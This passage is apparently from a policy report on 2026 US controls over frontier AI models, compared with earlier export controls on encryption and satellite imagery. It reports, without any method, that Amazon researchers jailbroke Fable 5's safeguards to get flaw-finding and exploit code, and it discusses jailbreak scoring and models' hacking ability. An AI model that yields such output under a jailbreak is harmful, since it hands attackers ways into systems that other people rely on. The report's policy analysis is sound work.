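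OpenAI divides access in a similar way. The public version of its GPT-6 Astra model, released in September, refuses advanced hacking requests, and the company said it would offer less restrictive safeguards through a programme called Daybreak.

A developer can set up an access programme quickly and knows its own model well. But if a model can find ways into other countries' networks, choosing who gets it is partly a foreign-policy decision. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that American officials thought some of Anthropic's partners were too closely linked to China. One was reportedly a South Korean telecommunications company.

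### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. The order gave officials 60 days to develop classified tests of how well AI models can attack computer systems. The director of the NSA uses the results to decide which models are "covered frontier models".

Officials also had to design a voluntary framework with the developers. Under it, a developer can ask whether a model it is working on is covered. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model, and work with officials to choose those partners.

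The tests cover only hacking, so the order would not apply to a model that could help make a pathogen but was poor at breaking into networks. The order also does not specify what should happen if officials find something alarming and the developer still wants to release the model. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the scheme could miss risks if major developers stayed out or if 30 days proved too short, and that hackers might target the sensitive information about models that federal computers would hold.

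Under Section 3(c) of the order, nothing in Section 3 authorizes compulsory licensing or approval of new models. Just Security argues that the President could not lawfully have created such a system through the order, because it cites no law that would support one. But another clause preserves departments' existing powers, and the Commerce Department used one of them ten days later.

### The letter of 12 June

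At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It was what export lawyers call an "is informed" letter, in which the Commerce Department tells a particular company that it needs a licence. Until further notice, Anthropic had to apply for a licence before exporting or transferring Fable 5 or Mythos 5, including by giving access to foreign nationals inside the United States, according to the main instruction, quoted in *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (Bloomberg report carried by News Times, 2026). Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties if the company disobeyed.

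The order took effect at once, and Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it couldn't tell foreign users from American ones.

The law firm Mayer Brown, in an article on Mondaq, identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence services in certain countries. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Lutnick named China and Russia. He did not give the evidence behind his concern.

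The government had recently learned of a report by Amazon, one of the Glasswing partners. Amazon's researchers had found a way round Fable 5's safeguards (a jailbreak) and used it to make the model identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic tested other models and found that several less capable ones, including Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same exploit.

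If these results are right, attackers could still get everything described in Amazon's report elsewhere after Fable 5 was switched off. But Anthropic had an interest in reaching this conclusion, and its tests covered only the method Amazon had reported. Officials could reasonably have seen a minor jailbreak as a sign that someone would find a worse one. Anthropic itself expects someone to eventually find a "universal" jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of forbidden abilities.

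The administration and Anthropic disagree about what happened before the letter. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports the administration's view that Anthropic had failed to respond seriously to the concerns. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same day as the letter, says the government had given the company only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak.

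### Treating access as an export

Export law has long covered sending software code or technical knowledge abroad. Anthropic's customers sent questions to its servers and got answers back, but received neither code nor technical knowledge. In 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department issued opinions that using software remotely in this way was not an export, as long as the provider did not transfer the code or underlying technology. Companies still relied on those opinions, which were on the department's website in June 2026.

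Lutnick's letter treated a foreign person's use of a model as a release of controlled technology. According to the Mondaq article, this was new, and so was treating the model itself as the controlled item instead of its weights or source code. The law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and Lutnick did not say what that item was. He also applied the licence requirement to every foreign person, although the regulation on military intelligence covers particular countries.

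A sensible argument for his approach is that controlling only the weights would miss the danger that worried officials. A model can supply a method of breaking into networks in an answer while its weights stay on the developer's servers. But the same reasoning might apply to any online service that finds software flaws, and nobody has tried to license most of those services. Congress was considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give the department power over remote access. Mayer Brown takes the bill as a sign that the department did not already have that power.

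In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether he had skipped the consultation and public notice that the 2018 law requires for emerging technologies. They also asked whether other models had the same abilities and who would decide when to restore access. Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing in part that it exceeded the department's powers. The department withdrew the controls after 18 days, so the courts may never rule on that claim.

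### Whether Mythos 5 stayed restricted

On 26 June Lutnick wrote again to say that Anthropic no longer needed a licence to supply Mythos 5 to the organisations listed in an annex. According to Semafor, the list had more than 100 American institutions, including major companies and government agencies. The exemption covered foreign employees of these organisations and of Anthropic. Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time", and he left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place.

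Four days later he lifted the controls on both models. The documents show that the legal restriction on Mythos 5 ended but that most people still couldn't use it. Some accounts nevertheless describe it as still restricted after June.

| Date | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Open to the public | A small number of Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | Off for everyone | Off for everyone |
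| 26 June | Still off | Listed American organisations may have it without a licence |
| 30 June | Licence requirement withdrawn | Licence requirement withdrawn |
| 1 July | Open to the public again | Back for a set of American organisations; Anthropic and the government still discussing other partners |

Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick as saying that the controls in the first letter "are withdrawn", and reports that he named both Mythos 5 and Fable 5. But Anthropic had never offered Mythos 5 to the public, and it has kept the same policy since. Its *Claude Mythos 5.2* page describes access to a later version, Mythos 5.1, as limited to a small set of vetted organisations.

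However, the company now had less freedom to choose those organisations. On the day the licence requirement ended, Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on access for the other Glasswing partners, including those abroad, even though it no longer needed a licence to serve them.

According to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards and releases for Fable, Mythos and "future models". DW adds that the government could reimpose the export controls if Anthropic didn't keep its commitments.

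Anthropic also trained a new classifier, which it says blocks Amazon's method more than 99 per cent of the time. The classifier also makes Fable 5 block more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

### GPT-5.6 and the choice of customers

On 26 June, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners instead of the general public. It said the government had asked it to do so, though it never received a public export order. OpenAI called the limited launch a short-term step. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that he had no objection to extensive safety testing but didn't like "the idea of the government picking the customers".

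In July the press reported that the White House was choosing who got access to new models, which the White House denied. The evidence that the government chose customers is stronger for Mythos 5 than for GPT-5.6, because Lutnick's annex was a government list. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI said only that it had shared its partners' names with the government, although Semafor described the partners as government-approved. Officials may have picked the partners, vetoed some or only read the names.

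Officials did influence the timing of the release. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the liberal Center for American Progress, cites an Axios report of 8 July that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch. It argues that the threat of export controls made OpenAI's cooperation voluntary in name only. *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, also describes the result as involuntary approval of new models.

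The June order contains no such requirement. But one company had just lost its newest products in an evening, so its main competitor would have been rash to treat a government request as optional.

### A framework that outsiders can't read

Officials finished the voluntary framework by the 1 August deadline. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it, or when companies would start using it. On 4 August officials went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and others. According to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*, even some of the largest developers had not seen the details before that day, although the order had told officials to design the framework with them.

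Smaller developers objected to the government keeping its framework private (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). By September a coalition of groups from the left and the right was asking the White House to publish it. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) notes that the government had largely left open-source developers out of the preview.

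The framework was still secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that the public didn't know, among other things, which models it covers or who can read it. It does not appear to have become public since.

A company that reads the framework early has an advantage, because it knows what officials will test and roughly how long they will take, and can plan its launch around the review. A newcomer may not learn that its model is covered until after it has promised the model to customers. The order lets any developer ask whether its model is covered, but this helps only developers that already suspect it might be.

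### Release, training and the White House Accord

The June letters and the framework deal with who may use a model after its developer has trained it. A review just before release comes too late to prevent an accident during testing, such as July's break-in at Hugging Face, or the theft of weights before a model has customers.

The White House Accord, which Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September, deals more directly with what happens inside the companies. It is voluntary and covers internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by company boards. The signatories met administration officials on 3 December and set dates for some of these measures, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

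By 31 December 2026, each company should have an internal team and an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models, and should announce how it will monitor whether its models enter computer systems in unexpected ways. The companies committed to having minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

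These dates make it easier to notice if a company does nothing. But the standards are still internal, so a company can meet the January deadline with weak ones. The Accord also lacks the legal force of the June letters, and the administration has not said it would use export controls against a signatory that missed a deadline. The government therefore has strong but legally doubtful power over access to finished models, and relies only on companies' promises about training and testing.

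### Comparison with earlier controls

American computer makers in the 1990s could look up the performance limit, although it was a poor guide to danger. In June 2026 Anthropic had no comparable way to know which abilities, or what kind of jailbreak, would lead the Commerce Department to act.

Officials have good reasons to keep the tests secret. Published questions would show attackers what the government fears most, and developers could train their models to do badly on them. Tech Policy Press' *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* suggests keeping the tests classified while publishing a simpler measure, based on computing power or general ability, so that developers know whether to expect a review.

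Jailbreaks need a threshold too, since every current model probably has some. Anthropic, working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others, has proposed scoring each jailbreak on four things:

- how much it adds to what a user could do with existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how easily someone could turn it into a real attack
- how easily others could find it.

Anthropic says Amazon's method would score low on the first criterion because weaker models could do the same. Since the companies would write the scale that governments used to judge their products, officials would need to check the scores themselves. The scale would still be better than arguing about how serious each jailbreak was after a model had been taken offline.

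Allies fared worse than under the 1996 computer rules, which exempted Western Europe and Japan. The June letter required the same permission for a British hospital as for a Russian spy agency. The first organisations to regain access to Mythos 5 were all American. Semafor reports that European officials were frustrated by their new dependence on Washington. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) warns that such restrictions could help Chinese developers win customers abroad.

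Companies also have few ways to appeal. The June order states that it creates no rights enforceable against the government in court. The 2018 export law exempts most decisions under it from the ordinary rules for challenging federal agencies, although challengers can still argue that the department exceeded its powers, as Legion LegalTech did. An appeal would also have to be quick to be worth much, because a model can lose much of its commercial value in a few months, and a lawsuit usually takes much longer than 18 days.

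The Commerce Department's defence is its speed. It acted three days after Anthropic released the models and fully withdrew the controls within three weeks. Congress would have taken longer. Officials could also adjust the controls as they learned more, first for one list of organisations and then for everyone. A department spokesman told Semafor that its work had protected both American leadership and security.

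The need to act quickly is a good argument for emergency powers, but it doesn't explain why the framework was still secret months later. The government could publish who makes the decision, how long a review lasts and how a developer can respond, all without revealing any test questions. It could also give a developer its reasons privately if they were too sensitive to publish.

The secrecy makes flexible decisions look like favouritism even when they aren't. When Lutnick sent his letter, the administration was already fighting Anthropic in court over the company's limits on military use. This does not prove that he acted out of revenge, and the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. But the Center also points out that, without published rules, a president could secretly give his own party early access and deny it to the other.

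The people arguing about this system do agree on some things. Anthropic says that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a fair and transparent process set out in law. The Center for American Progress would let a president restrict a model temporarily, as long as the restriction was disclosed and courts, and perhaps Congress, could overturn it. A power to restrict models, with legal checks on its use, seems the right basis for a law. Officials could still act within hours, but they would have to justify their decisions within days or weeks.

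### European and Chinese controls

European law already has some of these features. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, test the models, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw one. It can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the developer can challenge the fine in the EU's courts. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will reach the public compute threshold, so the notification can be due before training ends.

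The Commission is likely to move more slowly than Lutnick did, because it has to follow a formal procedure. It can take an American model off the European market, but it has no power to make Washington or Anthropic restore one, so the European companies that lost Fable 5 in June would have been no better off if the Commission's powers had started two months earlier.

China has controlled public access for longer. Since August 2023, companies there have had to pass a security assessment and register their algorithms before offering the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. These rules mostly cover the content a model produces, including political content, and deal much less with whether it could be used to break into a network. Since 2020, China has also required an export licence for some AI methods, including the kind TikTok uses to recommend videos.

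The Chinese government reportedly also plans to restrict access to China's best models. Countries that have turned to Chinese models in case the United States cuts off access again could then end up needing permission from one government or the other.

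## Removing controls when others gain the capability

An American licence requirement protects little if the buyer can get the same thing from another country. This was part of the reason the United States kept raising the performance level above which supercomputer exports needed a licence. Similarly, Europe's plans for its own navigation satellites made it less useful to degrade the civilian GPS signal. It is hard to decide when a rival product is similar enough to make a control pointless, and US export rules have a formal test for this.

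### The foreign-availability test

The test compares a controlled American item with a foreign one. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign Availability Determination Procedures and Criteria*, officials have to establish four things:

- The item comes from a source outside US jurisdiction.
- The country in question can actually get it, by making it or by buying it from somewhere else.
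- There is enough of it to make the American control ineffective.
- It is comparable in quality, including in whatever respect led the government to control the American version.

For a country such as China, "enough" means enough to meet its military needs.

A company usually starts the process, either because officials have refused it a licence or because it wants them to drop the control. It submits evidence such as foreign catalogues, photographs and sales figures. The Bureau, which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, consults the Defense and State Departments and the intelligence agencies. The Commerce Secretary must decide within four months of the start of the assessment and publish the result within five.

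If the foreign item passes, the Secretary approves the licence or removes the licence requirement, unless there is a separate foreign-policy reason to keep the requirement. The President can override the finding on national security grounds, but must then negotiate with the supplying country to end the supply.

Companies seem to have made little use of this procedure. An undated paperwork notice, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Submission for OMB Review; Comment Request*, counts two respondents, who would need an average of 255 hours each. The rules in force in June 2026 still list Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania among the countries to keep technology from, although all three joined NATO in 2004. They also allow up to four months for consulting CoCom, which closed in 1994.

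### Satellite images from 1992 to 2020

Commercial satellite imaging is an example of the same idea in a single industry. The Land Remote Sensing Policy Act of 1992 let private companies operate imaging satellites under a Commerce Department licence. At the time, France was selling images with a resolution of 10 metres (each pixel covered a square 10 metres wide), and Russia had begun to sell 2-metre ones.

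In March 1994 President Clinton issued a directive that encouraged American companies to compete in the satellite imagery market. In return, they had to accept what became known as shutter control, which let the government suspend the collection or sale of images of an area when national security or foreign policy required it. News organisations objected that this would let officials block reporting before publication.

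The government avoided that argument when it went to war in Afghanistan in October 2001. Space Imaging was then the only American company selling one-metre satellite images. The Pentagon's mapping agency bought exclusive rights to the company's pictures of Afghanistan for about two months, at about $1.9 million a month. Nobody could challenge the purchase in court as censorship, and the price was low because there was only one seller.

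A 1996 US law barred American companies from selling images of Israel more detailed than those routinely available from other commercial sources, which amounts to a foreign-availability test written into statute. Officials set the limit at 2 metres. A French satellite launched in 2011 could take much sharper pictures, but the United States did not change the limit until 2020. For most of a decade, the rule mainly stopped American companies from selling what a French company already sold. The new limit of 0.4 metres allows 25 times as many pixels for the same area.

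The government rewrote the general licensing rules in the same year. According to the National Law Review's *National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) Amends Licensing*, the Commerce Department recognised that foreign competition had grown and that its rules put American companies at a disadvantage. An earlier draft had sorted satellites into "low risk" and "high risk". The Space Review reports that the final version replaced these with three tiers, based on what was already on the market. The definitions below come from *Remote Sensing License Tiering* (2021) by NOAA, which issues the licences.

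| Tier | Who else can supply comparable images | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sources without a US licence, such as foreign companies | Minimal conditions |
| 2 | Only other US licence holders | The government can temporarily limit imaging |
| 3 | Nobody | The same, plus extra temporary conditions |

Officials only need to check what other companies sell to classify satellites by availability, whereas classifying them by risk would have required guessing what an enemy might do with an image. The Commerce Department also gave up the power to add conditions after issuing a licence, so companies can plan around the original conditions.

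The Pentagon worried most about radar satellites, which can track targets on the ground. Breaking Defense (2020) reports that the draft rule would have limited radar images to a resolution of 0.25 metres and banned sending the data abroad. The final rule instead made the extra conditions on Tier 3 last one year, with a limit on extensions. Early in 2023, 23 companies held Tier 3 licences. NOAA lifted restrictions on the tier that August, Breaking Defense reported. Under the final rule, officials who wanted to keep a restriction had to justify it again, whereas under the Israeli limit companies had to persuade officials to act.

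### Withholding images during the 2026 Iran war

The United States and Israel began attacking Iran on 28 February 2026. Within days Planet Labs, a Californian company with a large fleet of imaging satellites, delayed new pictures of the Gulf states and nearby conflict zones by four days. On 10 March it lengthened the delay to two weeks and extended the area to all of Iran. The company said it decided this after consulting experts inside and outside government, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Satellite companies restrict access to Middle East imagery amid Iran war*.

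Shakil (2026) reported for Reuters that Planet Labs told customers on 4 April that the US government had asked all imaging companies to withhold pictures of the Middle East war region indefinitely. AFP's *US Satellite Company Planet Labs Announces Blackout On Middle East War Pics* (2026) reports that Planet withheld all images since 9 March and would release them case by case, for urgent needs or in the public interest. Vantor, the other large American provider, also restricted access.

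Planet had restored its Middle East images by early July, according to SatNews' *Breaking Orbital Silence* (2026). But Euronews' *Washington kérésére műholdképeket tartanak vissza a közel-keleti háborúról* (2026) reported in late November that Planet was limiting them at Washington's request, including pictures of Gaza and southern Lebanon that people use to assess civilian harm.

All of this was formally voluntary, but the companies had a strong reason to agree because the US government is their main customer. A request also avoids the legal questions that an order would raise.

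Iran had another supplier, according to a Financial Times report based on leaked documents and relayed in Business Today's *From Silicon Valley to orbit*. The report said Iran's Revolutionary Guards bought a Chinese imaging satellite in September 2024 and used it to watch an air base in Saudi Arabia where American forces were stationed. China's foreign ministry says reports linking its commercial satellites to Iranian strikes are untrue. In May the United States imposed sanctions on several Chinese companies over images of American forces. A few weeks later, one of them, Chang Guang, was publishing pictures of Nvidia's and Apple's headquarters (Zhang 2026, *Chinese satellite company releases images of Nvidia, Apple HQs*).

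Critics therefore think the restriction mostly affected the wrong people. Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation, a non-profit that studies space security, said in *It probably will start a precedent* that the restriction seemed to affect what Americans could learn about the war more than it affected the fighting. Pictures had already helped to establish how badly a strike damaged an Iranian school. They had also shown more damage to American bases than the administration had acknowledged, according to Internazionale's *Se si spengono i satelliti* (2026).

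Withholding American images may still have hindered Iran somewhat, even if it could get Chinese ones. MizarVision, another of the sanctioned companies, had used images sold by Western satellite operators to track American forces, according to China in Space's *U.S. Sanctions Three Chinese Space Firms Over Alleged Iran Ties*.

A short delay seems easier to defend than an indefinite one. A four-day-old picture is nearly useless for hitting an aircraft that has since moved, but a journalist can still use it to show what happened to a school. Withholding the picture for months adds much less protection and removes most of the public benefit.

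The House Intelligence Committee has since asked for a plan to regulate the whole imaging industry, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Коммерческие спутниковые компании ограничивают съемку Ближнего Востока* (2026). Kevin O'Connell, who ran the Commerce Department's space office when it wrote the 2020 rule, objected that China could easily supply pictures of the same places.

### Encryption and the 40-bit limit

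The US government refused to apply the foreign-availability test to encryption software. It had put encryption on the munitions list in 1954, when almost all the customers were armies and diplomats. By the early 1990s banks and software companies needed it too. In 1992 the software industry and the National Security Agency agreed on quick approval for products with keys of 40 bits or fewer.

A key of n bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the number. In July 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American civil liberties group, showed how little protection the shorter keys gave. It built a machine for less than $250,000 that tested about 90 billion keys a second and found a 56-bit key in 56 hours.

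| Key length | Possible keys | Time to try them all at that speed |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10^12 | 12 seconds |
| 56 bits | 7.2 × 10^16 | 9 days |
| 128 bits | 3.4 × 10^38 | about 10^20 years |

Netscape, which made the leading web browser, produced a version with 128-bit encryption for Americans and a 40-bit one for export. Getting the American version was enough trouble that most people, even in the United States, ended up with the weaker export version.

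Foreigners could get strong encryption anyway. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released a free encryption program called PGP in 1991, and copies soon spread abroad over the internet. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of which used strong encryption.

President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list in November 1996. Companies could then export 56-bit products if they promised to add a way for the authorities to recover keys. But his order declared that encryption exports could do harm even where comparable foreign products existed, and the foreign-availability rules still exempt encryption items from mandatory review.

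The controls also faced a constitutional challenge. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption method he had written, and the State Department told him he needed an arms-export licence. He sued in 1995. A federal judge ruled that source code is speech and that the licensing system was an unlawful restraint on it. An appeal panel agreed by two votes to one in May 1999, but the full court withdrew that decision to rehear the case.

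It never did, because in January 2000 the government changed the rules. Companies could now export retail encryption products with keys of any length to most countries after a single technical review, and people could publish source code online if they notified the government.

### What the encryption controls achieved

The best argument for the controls is that they kept strong encryption from ordinary users. A careful spy or criminal could install PGP, but most people used whatever came with their browser or telephone. As long as American companies supplied most of the world's software with weak encryption by default, the NSA could read a great deal of traffic. The National Research Council, which advises the government on science, accepted in 1996 that the controls had slowed the spread of strong encryption abroad, though it recommended relaxing them.

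On this view, the foreign-availability test is the wrong test for encryption, because officials can find 167 strong products in catalogues and still be right that hardly anyone uses them.

The export controls kept weakening security long after they ended. In 2015 researchers discovered an attack called FREAK, which relied on export-grade keys that many web servers still supported. When a browser asked for a strong connection, an attacker in between changed the request to ask for the 1990s export version. The server then sent a 512-bit RSA key, which a faulty browser accepted and the attacker could break in a few hours for about $100. Roughly a third of secure websites were vulnerable to the attack when the researchers announced it, fifteen years after the controls ended.

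Analysts disagree about the overall value largely because the intelligence gains are classified, while the damaged websites and lost sales are public. The security flaws do show that weakening a product is a different policy from delaying it, because only weakening leaves flaws behind in other people's systems.

### How far open-weight models trail

AI companies could soon make the same argument that computer and satellite companies made. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimates that the best models with published weights trail the best closed ones by about four months. The UK's AI Security Institute puts the gap on hacking tasks at four to seven months.

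These are averages, and some abilities take longer to copy. Woodward and Rogoyski report that in the British and American test, Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps needed to break into a simulated company network. The leading American models averaged 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times.

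Whether this counts as comparable quality depends on what an attacker can afford. If each attempt had an independent 10 per cent chance of success, ten attempts would succeed at least once with a probability of

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65

So an attacker who tries repeatedly with an open model might do about as well as one who makes a single attempt with the best closed model. Repeated attempts would give defenders more chances to notice, but that difference is hard to write into a rule.

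The other criteria are easier to apply. Kimi K3 comes from a Chinese company, and anyone can download it. "Enough" would have to mean enough chips, since copying the weights is free. At one byte per parameter, its 2.8 trillion parameters take up 2.8 terabytes, so holding one copy would require at least 35 Nvidia H100s with 80 gigabytes of memory each. That requirement excludes most individuals, but few companies and no serious government.

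The lag will probably not grow just because frontier runs are becoming more expensive. A later developer has to match an ability that already exists, and the cost of doing so falls as methods improve. If that cost falls threefold each year, an ability that first cost $200 million to train would cost about $67 million after one year and $22 million after two. Distillation can reduce the cost further.

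### A four-month lead and a five-month review

The reason for a control on a frontier model can disappear before officials finish reviewing the control. The next table compares the time limits in several American procedures with a four-month lead.

| Procedure | Time limit | Share of the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Government preview under Executive Order 14409 | 30 days | a quarter |
| Ordinary export licence, unless it goes to the President | 90 days | three-quarters |
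| Foreign-availability decision after a company's request | 4 months | all of it |
| Published result of that decision | 5 months | more than all of it |

The controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lasted 18 days, about 15 per cent of such a lead, which is short enough for a control to make sense. A company that had followed the foreign-availability procedure instead would have got its answer in the autumn, after Anthropic had released newer models.

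A four-month average may also understate the lead that matters to officials. Developers often keep their best models private for a while before release, so a government that acts during testing has more time. Makers of open models may tune them for public benchmarks, which would make the gap look smaller than it is in practice.

### After the weights are out

Nobody can recall a model's weights once people have downloaded them. In this respect weights resemble PGP more than satellite images, which Planet could stop supplying in April because it still owned the satellites.

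Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help at the right points. Three such points are worth considering.

The supply of chips limits how many copies of a model someone can run and how quickly a rival can train the next one, but it is a poor barrier to smaller projects. According to Business Today, Chang Guang used 16 Nvidia A800s, the chip Nvidia designed to fall below the 2022 export limit, to train a model that identifies aircraft and warships in satellite images. CNBC could not establish whether anyone used that model in the Iranian attacks.

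Hosting companies can refuse to run a dangerous model or watch for customers who misuse it. This would affect the many users who rent computers, but not anyone who owns a few dozen chips. It might still be worth doing because most people take the easiest option, which is also why the NSA valued browsers with weak encryption.

A government can stop model weights from spreading only before they are published. The American export rule on weights, since withdrawn, did not cover published ones. A rule that did would probably face the constitutional argument Bernstein made. A judge might find a large file of numbers less like speech than human-readable source code is, but no court has settled this. Washington also has no power over what Moonshot publishes in Beijing, which only the Chinese government could stop.

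### A control that ends by itself

The temporary conditions on Tier 3 satellites could be a template for rules on a technology that changes this fast. Suppose officials restrict hosted access to a model on 1 March because it can break into well-defended networks. The order would name that ability and the test used to measure it. It would expire on 1 June unless officials reran the test on the best open-weight models and found that none came close to the restricted model. They could renew the order on the same terms, but only a limited number of times without approval from Congress.

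A new open model could also trigger an early review, so that a company would not have to wait for the scheduled date. To keep the control even though others had the capability, the President could override the finding but would have to give Congress a reason.

Officials would need to look at where a comparable model came from. Under the foreign-availability rules, they already ask companies how far the foreign item is based on American technology. If a Chinese developer had matched an American model by distilling it, removing the safeguards on the American model might make further copying easier. Two governments could also keep loosening controls in turn, each citing the other's latest release as the reason.

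Automatic expiry suits controls on hosted access, because officials who let one lapse by mistake can impose it again the next day. It is much less suitable for a ban on publishing weights. If the ban lapsed even briefly, the developer could publish the weights and publication could not be reversed, so the ban should remain until officials decide to lift it.

### The case for a few months' delay

Delaying others' access to a capability can be valuable if people use the time to prepare. The foreign-availability test leaves out this benefit because it counts a control as useless once others can get the item. In hacking, for example, software owners with early access to a model can find flaws before attackers use the same model to find them. Anthropic gave its Glasswing partners early access for this purpose.

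Suppose, with invented numbers, that defenders know about 10,000 serious flaws and repair a fifth of those remaining each month. After m months the number left is

10,000 × 0.8ᵐ

About 4,100 vulnerabilities remain after four months and 2,100 after seven. An attacker who gets a comparable model then will find far fewer ways in than on the first day. If defenders repair only 5 per cent a month, more than 8,100 are still open after four months and the delay has achieved little.

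The real rate varies widely between organisations. Woodward and Rogoyski suggest the immediate problem may be that models find flaws faster than organisations can fix them. They also cite a British estimate that one full attempt to attack a simulated company network cost about £65 in early 2026.

The delay argument therefore supports staged access but not the shutdown on 12 June. When Anthropic switched off both models, defenders lost them too, so for two weeks the lead over open models shrank while nobody could use either model to fix flaws. Officials who want to gain time would do better to give access first to hospitals, software companies and power operators, including those in allied countries, and to count how many flaws they fix. If they have fixed few after three months, renewing the control is unlikely to help, but funding repairs might.

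Some repairs, such as replacing the federal government's older encryption, will take longer than any lead a developer is likely to have.
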